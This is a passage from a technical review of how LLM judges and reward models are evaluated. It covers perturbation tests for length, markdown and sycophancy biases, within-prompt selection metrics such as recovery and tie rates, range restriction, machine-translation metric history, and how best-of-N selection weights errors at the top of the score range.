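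Skew = (1/*N*) Σ *m*ᵢ and Miscalibration = (1/*N*) Σ |*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|,

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if the model prefers the edited answer in pair *i*, *h*ᵢ is 1 if most people do, and both are otherwise 0.

The tests covered four reward models that shared a training set and three general models prompted to act as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models chose the list over the prose in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. Yet the reward models' choices differed from people's least often on lists, in around 15% of pairs, because people liked the lists too. A test that required the score to stay the same would have flagged structure as the worst of the five biases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's in more than half the pairs. The prompted judges were especially biased toward flattery, choosing the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85%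 of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Averaged over the five features, the conflict rate was 39.4%, compared with 50% for a coin toss, but not all of it is bias. The conflict rate can never be lower than the gap between the model's skew and people's skew, and that gap averaged 20.5 points. So about half of the conflict reflects a consistent lean towards or away from the edited answers. In the rest, the model and people chose the edited answer equally often, but in different pairs. Some of that is surely noise, since three votes are weak evidence of a preference when two answers are nearly equal. People could also declare a tie, which the formula as written counts as a vote against the edited answer, and this makes a model that leans towards the edit look worse.

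The correlations are harder to dismiss. The difference in how much of a feature two answers contained correlated, on average, at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models' training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, people had preferred the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. A mild preference in the data seems to have become a strong one in the models.

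### Blank lines and extra spaces

Layout changes make the cleanest perturbation test because every word stays the same, so nothing justifies a different score. Dev and colleagues ran three layout tests, which changed the blank lines between paragraphs, the spaces within lines, or the indentation. They also paraphrased answers, lengthened and shortened them, and rewrote some to reverse the correct label. Another test repeated the original items unchanged. The table shows the share of items that received the expected label, averaged over four judges.

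| Test | PERSUADE (student essays) | HarmBench (harmful responses) | FORTRESS (security misuse) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three layout changes | 35.0%, 52.5%, 40.0% | 61.7%, 55.0%, 50.0% | 72.5%, 82.5%, 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | not reported | 72.5% |
| Reversed label | not run | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| No change | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |

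On the essays and on HarmBench, the judges' lowest averages came from layout tests, and Dev and colleagues conclude that format changes do more harm than wording changes. The bottom row of the table weakens that conclusion. The judges gave unedited essays the expected score only 37.5% of the time, a lower rate than in two of the three layout tests. The essays have six possible scores, and a judge that misgrades the original will usually misgrade the edited version too, for reasons unrelated to layout.

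The average size of the errors on the essays supports the same conclusion. In the worst layout test, the judges were off by 1.3 points on average, compared with 0.8 for unedited essays. In the other two layout tests, they were off by 0.5 and 0.7, less than for unedited essays.

The HarmBench results are better evidence for a layout effect, since all three layout results fall below the 68.2% for unchanged items. But each test used only about ten items, and with four judges, a difference of 18 points is about seven verdicts out of forty. The effect may well be real, but its size will be unknown until someone tests more items and compares each judge's score for the edited text with its own score for the original.

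The reversed labels deserve more attention than they have received, because the judges on FORTRESS recognised only half of the answers whose correct label had changed. Ignoring blank lines is of little value in a judge that misses such changes.

### Has length bias gone away?

Two large comparisons of judges give opposite answers. Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the Pearson correlation between the difference in length of two responses and the judge's verdict. On MT-Bench it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they recommend that researchers stop treating length bias as a leading concern in standard pairwise judging. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, intervened instead. He showed judges 50 pairs of a short answer and an expanded version, written to add elaboration but no new facts, and calculated

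bias = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer − share in which it prefers the shorter one.

If there are no ties, a bias of +0.40 means the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time. He tested markdown (markup for headings, bullet points and bold text) the same way, by pairing markdown answers with plain prose versions of the same content. All five of his judges are also among the 21.

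| Judge | Length correlation, Norman and colleagues | Length bias, Soumik | Markdown bias, Soumik |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The two length measures can differ because they detect different things. In the model that Maia Polo and colleagues use to correct for features such as length, a judge's preference between two answers is β*q* + γℓ, where *q* and ℓ are the differences in quality and length, and γ is the length bias. On natural pairs, the covariance of that preference with length is

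β cov(*q*, ℓ) + γ var(ℓ).

The correlation therefore reflects the net relationship in one data set, including any real advantage of longer answers. It should be positive even for an unbiased judge wherever longer answers are better, and it can be zero for a biased judge if the longer answers in the data happen to be worse. Padding is meant to hold *q* at zero, which leaves only γ.

Both results could be right, but it would take a remarkable coincidence for the two terms to cancel for 21 judges with different biases. The correlations are also smaller than chance would lead us to expect. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a true correlation of zero by about 0.02 in either direction, yet all 21 values lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The judges saw the same pairs, so these aren't 21 independent results, but the pattern suggests that something in the calculation made the values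 so small. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. If they recorded the verdicts by position without reversing the length difference to match, the two orders would cancel and any consistent judge would come out near zero. Their definition does not rule this out. At the very least, the correlations are poor grounds for declaring the problem solved, and Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their single prompt.

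The padding results come from only 50 pairs, so the margin of error is about ±0.25. The biases of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly above zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline, and those of GPT-4o and Claude could easily be zero, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers is unproven. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the model that wrote the expansions produced a text shorter than the original, so the "longer answer" in those pairs is the original. Where the expansion did add length, it may also have improved the answer. The originals averaged 64 words, and some readers would welcome a fuller explanation even if it added no facts. No people rated the length pairs, so the excess effect is unknown.

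As a control, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. This shows that GPT-4o and Claude reward length when it adds content, and they don't seem to otherwise. The control can't show whether the other three judges preferred the content or just the length, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would have scored 100%.

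The evidence suggests that at least two widely used judges from 2024 and 2025 tended to prefer a longer version of much the same answer, while some other judges from the same period did not. Cruder padding may be easier to spot. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) padded answers by repeating sentences already in them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, preferred the padded version in only 3 of 40 comparisons in English (7.5%), but in 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%).

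Length can also count against an answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models picked the right solution over a wrong one on school mathematics problems, then repeated the test after a language model had lengthened the right solution from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model picked the right solution more often when it was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to keep them from favoring length, picked it less often. These newer models were overcorrected and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long right one.

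### Markdown, and what people made of it

Soumik's markdown effects are larger than his length effects for every judge except Llama, where the two are about equal. They are also better measured, because he showed each pair in both orders. The markdown effects vary a good deal by topic. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version every time, but on creative writing their biases were only +0.25 and 0.00. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing, with a bias of −0.45.

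Headings and bullet points may improve a technical answer, so Soumik checked whether people preferred them. He and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 pairs, and together they picked markdown 57% of the time. Among the LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked markdown in 97% of the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, Claude in 83%, Llama in 73% and GPT-4o in 53%.

The human figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way because it comes from so few choices, and one of the two people who made them had designed the study. They agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, little more than chance. Even so, the gaps for both Gemini models and Claude are too wide for sampling error to explain, though it could explain Llama's. This is the most convincing result in the study because it is the only one that includes people's response to the same edit. Without that comparison, a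 markdown bias of +0.76 would be impossible to interpret. Thirty pairs are too few to divide by topic, so we can't tell whether people also like markdown more in technical answers.

### Hedged answers and sabotaged transcripts

Hedging is harder to classify than padding, because "I'm not entirely sure" carries information. A direct correct answer is arguably better than a hesitant one, so the score may reasonably move. Fein and colleagues therefore did not require it to stay put. They required a particular order instead:

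*r*(correct) ≥ *r*(correct, hedged) ≥ *r*(wrong, hedged) ≥ *r*(wrong).

One test used questions with known answers and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of the answers being judged. A judge may score a correct answer lower for hesitating, but should still score it above a wrong one, and should score a wrong answer higher when it admits doubt.

None of the five reward models ranked the responses in the expected order. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy in ranking it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, they scored the confident one higher. This test doesn't need human ratings because the known answers determine which response should rank higher.

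A related test changes the question but keeps the answers the same. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

Editing an agent's transcript tests whether a judge detects a bad step in a long task. In the Judge Reliability Harness, a language model changed individual messages so that the agent broke one of the grading rules, while keeping the rest of the transcript coherent. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. When the edits removed violations instead, Claude Opus 4.5 judged 15 of 16 transcripts correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 12 correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 seems too lenient and Gemini 2.5 Pro too strict, though the difference rests on a handful of transcripts.

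KC has designed a finer set of edits for the same purpose, including a wrong argument in a tool call, a missing intermediate step and a result that the tool never returned. One edit pads the transcript with redundant steps to test whether a judge rates the work higher because the transcript is longer. These edits have no published results yet.

### Correcting a bias that a test has found

An edited pair can also serve as a training example, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used it that way. They added a feature such as jargon to answers that people had already rejected, then trained the reward models to keep preferring the accepted answer. The average gap in skew between models and people halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The conflict rate fell much less, from 39.4% to 32.5%, as one would expect if part of it was never bias. Conflicts over vagueness dropped by 22.8 points and those over jargon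 by 17.1. Conflicts over structure and sycophancy rose by about four or five points, because the reward models had not favoured those features more than people did, and the training pushed them below the human level. (Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use surface edits differently, giving less weight in training to the pairs on which such an edit moves the reward model most.)

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. They record its internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading a text, for answers with and without a feature. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction **p**, and they remove that direction from the activation **h** for each new answer:

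**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**.

For the older reward model, this correction cut the rank correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 on a benchmark of general preferences. It also reduced the penalty for hedging, and average accuracy across the five reward models changed by no more than a point. It didn't work for the reward models' tendency to agree with users. Every change that made them less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion also made them worse in some other way, such as making them less likely to accept a right one.

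Changing the judge's prompt takes less work than either method, but it can reduce one bias while increasing another. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before choosing, the markdown bias fell from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. The same instruction moved GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to +0.26.

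## The case for testing the selection: the judge picks the better answer to the same prompt

In best-of-N selection, the judge chooses only among answers to the same prompt, so scoring every candidate 20 points too high doesn't change its choice. Most of the measures described so far pool answers to many prompts, so a judge can do well on them just by telling easy prompts from hard ones.

A selection test tries out the choice itself. The researcher collects several answers to each prompt, obtains a reference label for every answer, and lets the judge pick one answer per prompt. Four measures describe how well it does:

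- Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the answer with the highest reference label, with ties broken at random.
- Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures.
- The tie rate is the share of same-prompt pairs in which both answers get the same score.
- Within-prompt correlation is the correlation between judge and reference after the researcher has subtracted each prompt's average from both.

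Written out,

recovery = (average label of the judge's picks − average label of random picks) / (average label of the best answers − average label of random picks).

A judge that always picks the best answer has a recovery of 100%, and one that does worse than chance has a negative recovery. Unlike top-1 accuracy, recovery gives credit for picking an answer that is nearly the best.

On prompt 7 of the invented data, people rated G, H, I and J at 4, 4, 5 and 3. The judge gave all four a 5, so the system has to choose at random, and recovery is 0% even though Spearman's ρ over the ten answers is 0.94. Suppose the judge had given one of the four an extra point:

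| Judge's favourite on prompt 7 | Spearman's ρ, all ten answers | Top-1 accuracy | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J (padded) | 0.87 | 0% | −100% |
| None, all four tied | 0.94 | 25% | 0% |
| I (the best) | 0.97 | 100% | 100% |

Going from the worst possible choice to the best changes ρ by only 0.10, and most researchers would accept all three values.

### Four answers to each of 5,000 prompts

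Landesberg ran this test on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidate answers from Meta's Llama models. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with identical instructions, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from a model with 405 billion parameters. The judge, identified in the study as GPT-5, scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The reference label was a quality score between 0 and 1 that came with the data.

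The overall correlation between judge and reference was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. The judge gave the same score to about 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, and on 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Recovery was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%), so a system that relied on this judge would get about a fifth of the improvement possible with a perfect selector.

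### Splitting the correlation in two

The gap between 0.47 and 0.27 arises because an overall correlation combines two kinds of agreement. Each judge score *S* and reference label *O* is the sum of its prompt's average, μ, and the answer's deviation from that average, ε:

*S* = μ_S + ε_S and *O* = μ_O + ε_O.

The deviations average zero within every prompt, so the cross terms vanish and

cov(*S*, *O*) = cov(μ_S, μ_O) + cov(ε_S, ε_O).

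Let *b*_S and *b*_O be the shares of the variance in judge scores and reference labels that lie between prompts. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

*r* = *r*_between √(*b*_S *b*_O) + *r*_within √[(1 − *b*_S)(1 − *b*_O)].

In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in judge scores and 81% of the variance in reference labels lay between prompts. Some of this comes from having only four answers per prompt, since their averages would account for a quarter of the variance even if prompts made no difference. With these shares, the formula becomes *r* = 0.77 *r*_between + 0.22 *r*_within. The within-prompt part contributes 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.06, and the other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts received good answers.

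A judge with the same agreement between prompts but no ability to choose among answers to the same prompt would therefore still have an overall correlation of 0.41. If its within-prompt correlation were 1, its overall correlation would be only 0.63. In the invented data, the judge's average on every prompt is exactly one point above people's, so its between-prompt correlation is 1, and the within-prompt part contributes nothing to the overall correlation.

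In an ideal case, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, ρ. Suppose that judge scores and reference labels both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that no scores tie. An answer with judge score *S* then has an expected label of ρ*S*. The highest of the judge's N scores is, on average, as large as the highest of the N labels, so the judge's pick has an expected label ρ times that of the best answer. A random pick has an expected label of 0, so recovery equals ρ. This would predict a recovery of 27% for the judge in the main experiment. Landesberg attributes the lower observed recovery to ties and to scores that don't fit the ideal case.

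### Where the reference labels come from

Landesberg reused the reference labels from an earlier project unchanged. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) appears to describe that project, since it used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sources of answers, including one instructed to answer badly. Its reference labels were GPT-5's scores from 0 to 100, divided by 100, and its judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a small model about 16 times cheaper to run. The labels in the main experiment therefore probably show which answer a stronger model would score highest, and are not human ratings or ground truth.

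The judge in the main experiment may not have been GPT-5 either. Landesberg reports a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of 0 for the judge, but Landesberg and Narayan note that this setting was unavailable for GPT-5. If both sets of scores came from GPT-5, an overall correlation of 0.47 would mean that GPT-5 scored inconsistently. Yet in a small side experiment, GPT-5 scored answers one at a time and reached a recovery of 79.8%. GPT-4.1-nano, tested against the newer GPT-5.2, had an overall correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, almost the same as in the main experiment. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed a public sample from the earlier project, whose documentation also lists GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5 as the source of the labels. The most likely explanation is that the main results describe GPT-4.1-nano.

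None of this affects the algebra, which holds for any two sets of scores. It does affect how to interpret the 21%, because low recovery by a small, cheap model is weak evidence about what a leading model can do. Noise in the labels also lowers the figure. GPT-5 scored each answer only once, with some randomness, so the "best" answer sometimes scored highest only by chance. If half of the within-prompt variance in the labels were noise, even a judge that knew each answer's true quality would recover only about 71% (√0.5) in the ideal case.

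### Other judges and other answers

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall *r* | Within-prompt *r* | Tie rate | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

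The within-prompt correlation is lower than the overall one for every judge. GPT-5.2 is well ahead of the other judges, but if GPT-5 wrote the labels, some of that lead may come from the similarity between the two OpenAI models.

The table also gives some support for using the overall correlation, which ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Someone choosing among these judges for these answers would have made the same choice with the overall correlation as with recovery. Judges that are better at telling prompts apart are probably also better at telling answers apart.

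The overall correlation is much less useful across different sets of answers. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg drew all four answers from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, as a real best-of-N system would. GPT-4.1-mini was again the judge, and GPT-5.2 supplied the labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, higher than this judge's 0.56 in the table, but recovery was 2.2% instead of 43.6%. The exact recovery is uncertain with so few prompts, but the pilot shows that a judge with a respectable overall correlation can produce almost no gain when it selects answers.

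Landesberg tested selection against ground truth using 512 mathematics problems from the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. Each problem had a known answer and 32 attempted solutions. Only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems, so these differences could distort the overall correlation less. The overall correlation was 0.38, the correlation within problems was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

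A selection test can also mislead if its candidates are unlike those the judge will compare in use. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answer to each prompt's candidates, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four answers.

Similar within-prompt correlations can go with very different recovery. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, a correlation of 0.63 went with 86.7% recovery, while on HelpSteer2, a collection of human-rated answers, 0.62 went with 49.5%. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The curve behind that advice gives 25% recovery at a correlation of 0.17, but the main experiment recovered only 21% at 0.27. Measuring recovery directly is safer, and it uses the same labels as measuring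 the correlation.

### Ties, and whether comparing pairs removes them

Ties limit selection because the system has to break them at random. Judges create many ties by using a few values far more than the rest. In the 480 labelled answers Sood examined, 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85. Having only about twenty distinct scores is a smaller problem. In Landesberg's simulation, replacing continuous scores with twenty levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while using five levels lowered it to 40.8%.

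Researchers in machine translation had already faced the question of how to count such ties. *Ties Matter* (2023) examines correlations calculated separately for each source text, and criticises an older version of Kendall's τ that treats every tie as an error. For selection, a tie should count as half rather than as an error, because a random choice between two tied answers is right half the time. Dropping the ties makes the judge look better than it is. In the main experiment, the judge agreed with the reference on 67.6% of the pairs it did not tie, but on only 55.2% when ties counted as half.

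Asking the judge to compare two answers directly prevents it from giving both an 85. On the 7,000 pairs described earlier, Landesberg found that switching from pointwise scores to pairwise verdicts raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. The 21.1% isn't comparable to the 21.0% from the main experiment, because choosing between two answers is a different task from choosing among four. Also, 500 of the pairs matched an ordinary answer with a deliberately bad one, which is an easy choice.

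Even the comparison on identical pairs is doubtful if the pointwise scores came from GPT-4.1-nano and the pairwise verdicts from GPT-5. Some of the gain would then come from using GPT-5, which is a better model and whose own scores served as the reference.

Landesberg's smaller experiments compared pointwise scoring with pairwise comparison, using the same judge and four candidates, and pointwise scoring had higher recovery. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% from pointwise scores and 12.3% from comparing all six pairs. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% and 68.6%. The pairwise method also used more than twice as many tokens. However, six calls per prompt cover each pair in only one order, so a preference for the first or second position could have distorted the pairwise verdicts.

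Swapping the order of the answers exposes such distortions but brings back some of the ties. The four small open models that Yu and colleagues tested reversed their verdicts so often that 24% to 45% of pairs ended in a tie. The consistent verdicts were right more than 85% of the time.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes similar instability in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their verdicts often flipped when a comparison was repeated, including on questions where their pointwise scores for the two answers were nearly equal. A verdict that flips is poor evidence that one answer is better. It does little harm in selection, since the alternative is a random choice, unless the judge favours something irrelevant such as length or position.

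Averaging repeated pointwise scores also breaks ties, but the benefit seems small. On 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, which reduced the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking most of the ties apparently revealed little about which answer was better. The 48.4% is well above the 31.6% in the main experiment, so the two accuracies probably use different definitions, and only the rise is informative.

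Asking the judge how unsure it is can help decide which prompts need a second opinion. Landesberg had the judge give a 95% interval with each score, then sent the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals to the reference for the final choice. This captured 26% of the possible improvement over sending a random quarter. Sending the prompts with the smallest gap between the top two scores captured only 5%, because that gap was nearly always zero.

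Recalibration does not solve the problem, because a monotone map leaves the order within each prompt unchanged. Isotonic regression raised the five judges' overall correlations by 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. Adding answer length to the recalibration raised the overall correlation by 38% and recovery by 2.6 points. But agreement on the pairs without ties fell by 3.7 points, so much of the gain in recovery came from breaking ties rather than from judging answers better. A developer who tuned a judge for overall correlation could mistake these changes for a large improvement in selection.

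### Comparing whole systems

Defenders of the overall correlation can reply that many evaluators never choose between single answers and instead want to know which system is better over thousands of prompts. Landesberg agrees that aggregate measures can suit that purpose, and results from the earlier project support this. Landesberg and Narayan found that average scores from GPT-4.1-nano put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the same order as GPT-5's labels did, and 94.4% after recalibration that took length into account. Of the ten pairs, four included the deliberately bad system and one matched a model with a copy of itself, so both percentages average over some very easy comparisons and an almost impossible one.

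This success comes from averaging out random errors, and not from the agreement between prompts that dominates the overall correlation. If systems A and B answer the same *n* prompts, the difference between their average scores is

(1/*n*) Σ (*S*_A − *S*_B),

where each term compares two answers to one prompt. Whatever raises or lowers both scores on a prompt cancels out. The 0.41 that between-prompt agreement contributed to the overall correlation is therefore as irrelevant here as it is in best-of-N. Agreement between prompts matters for other purposes, such as finding the prompts on which every system does badly.

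*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows a bias that averaging can't remove, by using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. When a graded model made the same mistake as the grader, the grader marked the wrong answer correct. As a result, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated the accuracy of stronger models. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) likewise warn that a judge's biases, such as a preference for its own answers, can distort comparisons between models. *Correlated Errors* recommends using ground truth to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model it grades.

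## Why a high overall correlation can hide errors at the top of the score range

A judge with a respectable overall correlation can be poor at choosing among answers to the same prompt, partly because of ties and differences between prompts. But even if a judge scores answers to only one prompt and gives each a different score, its scores can correlate at 0.94 with true quality while the answers it scores highest are worthless.

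A judge's scores can correlate well with human ratings overall and still be wrong about the best answers, for three reasons. Good answers vary less in quality than answers in general, so errors of the same size change their order more. Few answers receive the highest scores, so mistakes about them barely affect a correlation over all answers. Finally, choosing the answer with the highest score favours answers that the judge has overrated.

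### When all the answers are good

A correlation depends on how much the answers differ in quality as well as on how accurately the judge scores them. A judge that is usually off by half a point will rank answers well if their quality runs from 1 to 5, but badly if it runs from 4 to 4.5. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

Let *r* be the correlation over all answers, and let *k* be the standard deviation of quality in a narrower group divided by the standard deviation over all answers. If the judge responds to quality equally strongly everywhere and its errors are the same size everywhere, the correlation in the narrower group is

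*r*′ = *kr* / √(1 − *r*² + *k*²*r*²).

This is the earlier formula, *r* = *b*σₓ / √(*b*²σₓ² + σₑ²), with *k*σₓ in place of σₓ. If *r* is 0.8 and the spread shrinks to 30% of its original value, *r*′ is 0.24/√(0.36 + 0.0576) = 0.37. A drop that large is realistic because, when quality follows a bell curve, the best 10% of answers have 41% of the full spread and the best 1% have 31%. The same judge's correlation would be 0.48 within the best 10% and 0.38 within the best 1%.

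The judge's errors are no larger for the best answers than for the rest, so a low correlation among strong answers is not evidence of a special weakness there. But someone who has to choose among strong answers should expect a correlation of only 0.37 among them, whatever the judge's correlation over all answers. Under the formula, restricting the range can shrink a positive correlation towards zero but can't make it negative. If the correlation among the top answers is reliably negative, the judge is making errors there that it doesn't make elsewhere.

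*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares a judge's ratings with a human annotator's on 180 outputs, both overall and within bands of the judge's rating. It warns that the restricted range within each band lowers the correlation there. Restricted range does not lower the average difference between the two raters in the same way. The human was more lenient than the judge, and the gap was largest on the outputs that the judge rated lowest.

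An extreme case comes from *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law. On some criteria, the judge gave the same score to all 15 solutions written by language models, so Pearson's *r* is undefined for them. The test set also had 30 solutions written by people. Pooling all 45 could produce a respectable correlation, but it would not measure how well the judge ranks those 15.

### What happened in machine translation

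Researchers in machine translation encountered this problem before LLM judges became common. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests automatic metrics each year by comparing their scores for translation systems with human ratings. In 2019, the metrics that use a human reference translation generally had correlations above 0.8 across all systems. The organisers then dropped the weakest systems from the comparison one at a time. For seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlations fell to near zero or became negative by the time only the best four systems remained.

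Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tested how much the high correlations between translation metrics and human ratings depended on a few very bad systems. They removed every system whose human rating was unusually far from the median. For English to Kazakh, removing two of 11 systems lowered the correlation for BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with the reference translation, from 0.85 to 0.58. For English to German, removing two of 22 systems lowered the correlation for another metric, YiSi-2, from 0.92 to −0.01. YiSi-2's scores had distinguished the worst system from the others but were useless for ranking the rest.

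Outliers sometimes lower a metric's correlation with human ratings rather than raise it. In Gujarati-to-English translation, most metrics had scored a poor system too high, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

Mathur and colleagues doubted that metrics become less reliable for better systems. A correlation calculated on only four systems can vary widely. In German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with the human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation on the top four was −1. They also calculated correlations for groups of the same size from the worst systems to the best and found no consistent trend. They suggested instead that the best systems were sometimes so close in quality that their order in the human ratings was partly due to chance. The negative values from 2019 are therefore weak evidence of errors specific to the top,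 but the results do show that a correlation of 0.9 across all systems is little evidence that a metric can compare similar systems accurately.

Noise in the human ratings also matters more when the systems being compared are close in quality. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) studied 1,324 pairs of translation systems. They treated human ratings as right on average but noisy, and metrics as biased but consistent. When two systems were close, or when there were few human ratings, a metric could pick the better system more often than the ratings did. A low correlation among strong systems can therefore be partly due to noise in the human ratings.

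Even within a narrow range of quality, better metrics rank systems more accurately. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, compared metrics on only the five best systems for each language pair. Kendall's τ averaged 0.39 for BLEU and 0.65 for a version of their own metric, COMET, which they had trained on human ratings. This means BLEU put about 69% of system pairs in the right order and COMET about 83%. The results varied widely between language pairs, as expected with only ten system pairs in each.

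### A fault in one answer out of a hundred

Among good answers alone, the restricted range of scores lowers the correlation, so an accurate judge looks weak. A judge may also be wrong about the answers it scores highest, and a high correlation over all answers can hide those errors.

Suppose a judge scores a very large number of answers to one prompt, with no ties. Let *u* be an answer's score rank, meaning the share of the other answers that score lower. Each answer's true quality equals *u*, except that the top 1% of answers by score have a quality of 0, perhaps because they all contain something the judge badly overrates.

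Most tests would miss this fault:

- Pearson's correlation between score rank and quality is 0.94, and so is Spearman's.
- The judge orders 98% of randomly chosen pairs correctly.
- If a researcher divides the answers into ten equal bands by score, average quality is 0.85 in both the ninth band and the top one. The curve looks flat at the top, although it really rises almost to 1 and then drops to 0.
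- A random sample of 100 labelled answers has a 37% chance of containing none of the worthless ones.

A correlation calculated within the top tenth of scores would expose the fault, because it is −0.44.

Best-of-N selection also exposes the error if N is large enough. The average quality of the chosen answer is N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N + 1). The table compares this with what the average would be if the top 1% of answers were as good as their scores implied.

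| Candidates (N) | Quality without the fault | Quality with the fault | Chance that the chosen answer is worthless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 4% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 47% |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 92% |

Quality peaks at 0.81 with nine or ten candidates. With 64, the system does hardly better than picking at random, and with 256 it does far worse. The judge's correlation is 0.94 throughout. Quality falls after the peak because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include an answer the judge overrates, and one such answer is enough for the system to choose wrongly.

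### How best-of-N weights the ranks

The numbers in the table come from a general identity. A candidate with score rank *u* wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower. Each of them does so with probability *u*, so if the system draws them independently, the probability that all of them do is *u*^(N − 1). Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so the winner's rank has probability density N*u*^(N − 1). If *Q*(*u*) is the average true quality of answers at rank *u*, the expected quality of the chosen answer is

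*V*(N) = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) N*u*^(N − 1) d*u*.

With one candidate, every rank counts equally. With two, an answer's weight is proportional to its rank. With 64, nearly half the weight is in the top 1%. In the example, *Q*(*u*) is *u* up to 0.99 and 0 after that, and the integral gives the formula above.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity, which it credits to earlier work, to derive when adding candidates can lower expected quality. This can't happen if *Q* never falls as the score rises. If *Q* rises and then falls, expected quality has at most one peak as candidates are added. More generally, the best-of-N curve can't have more turning points than *Q*.

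This is because an extra candidate changes the outcome only when it scores higher than the current best. The system then gains or loses the difference in quality between the two ranks. When the system already has N candidates, the current best usually lies near the top 1/N of scores, so the benefit of one more depends on whether *Q* is still rising there. The score-conditional curve described earlier is therefore enough to predict best-of-N results, provided that the researcher plots it by rank within each prompt and in enough detail near the top.

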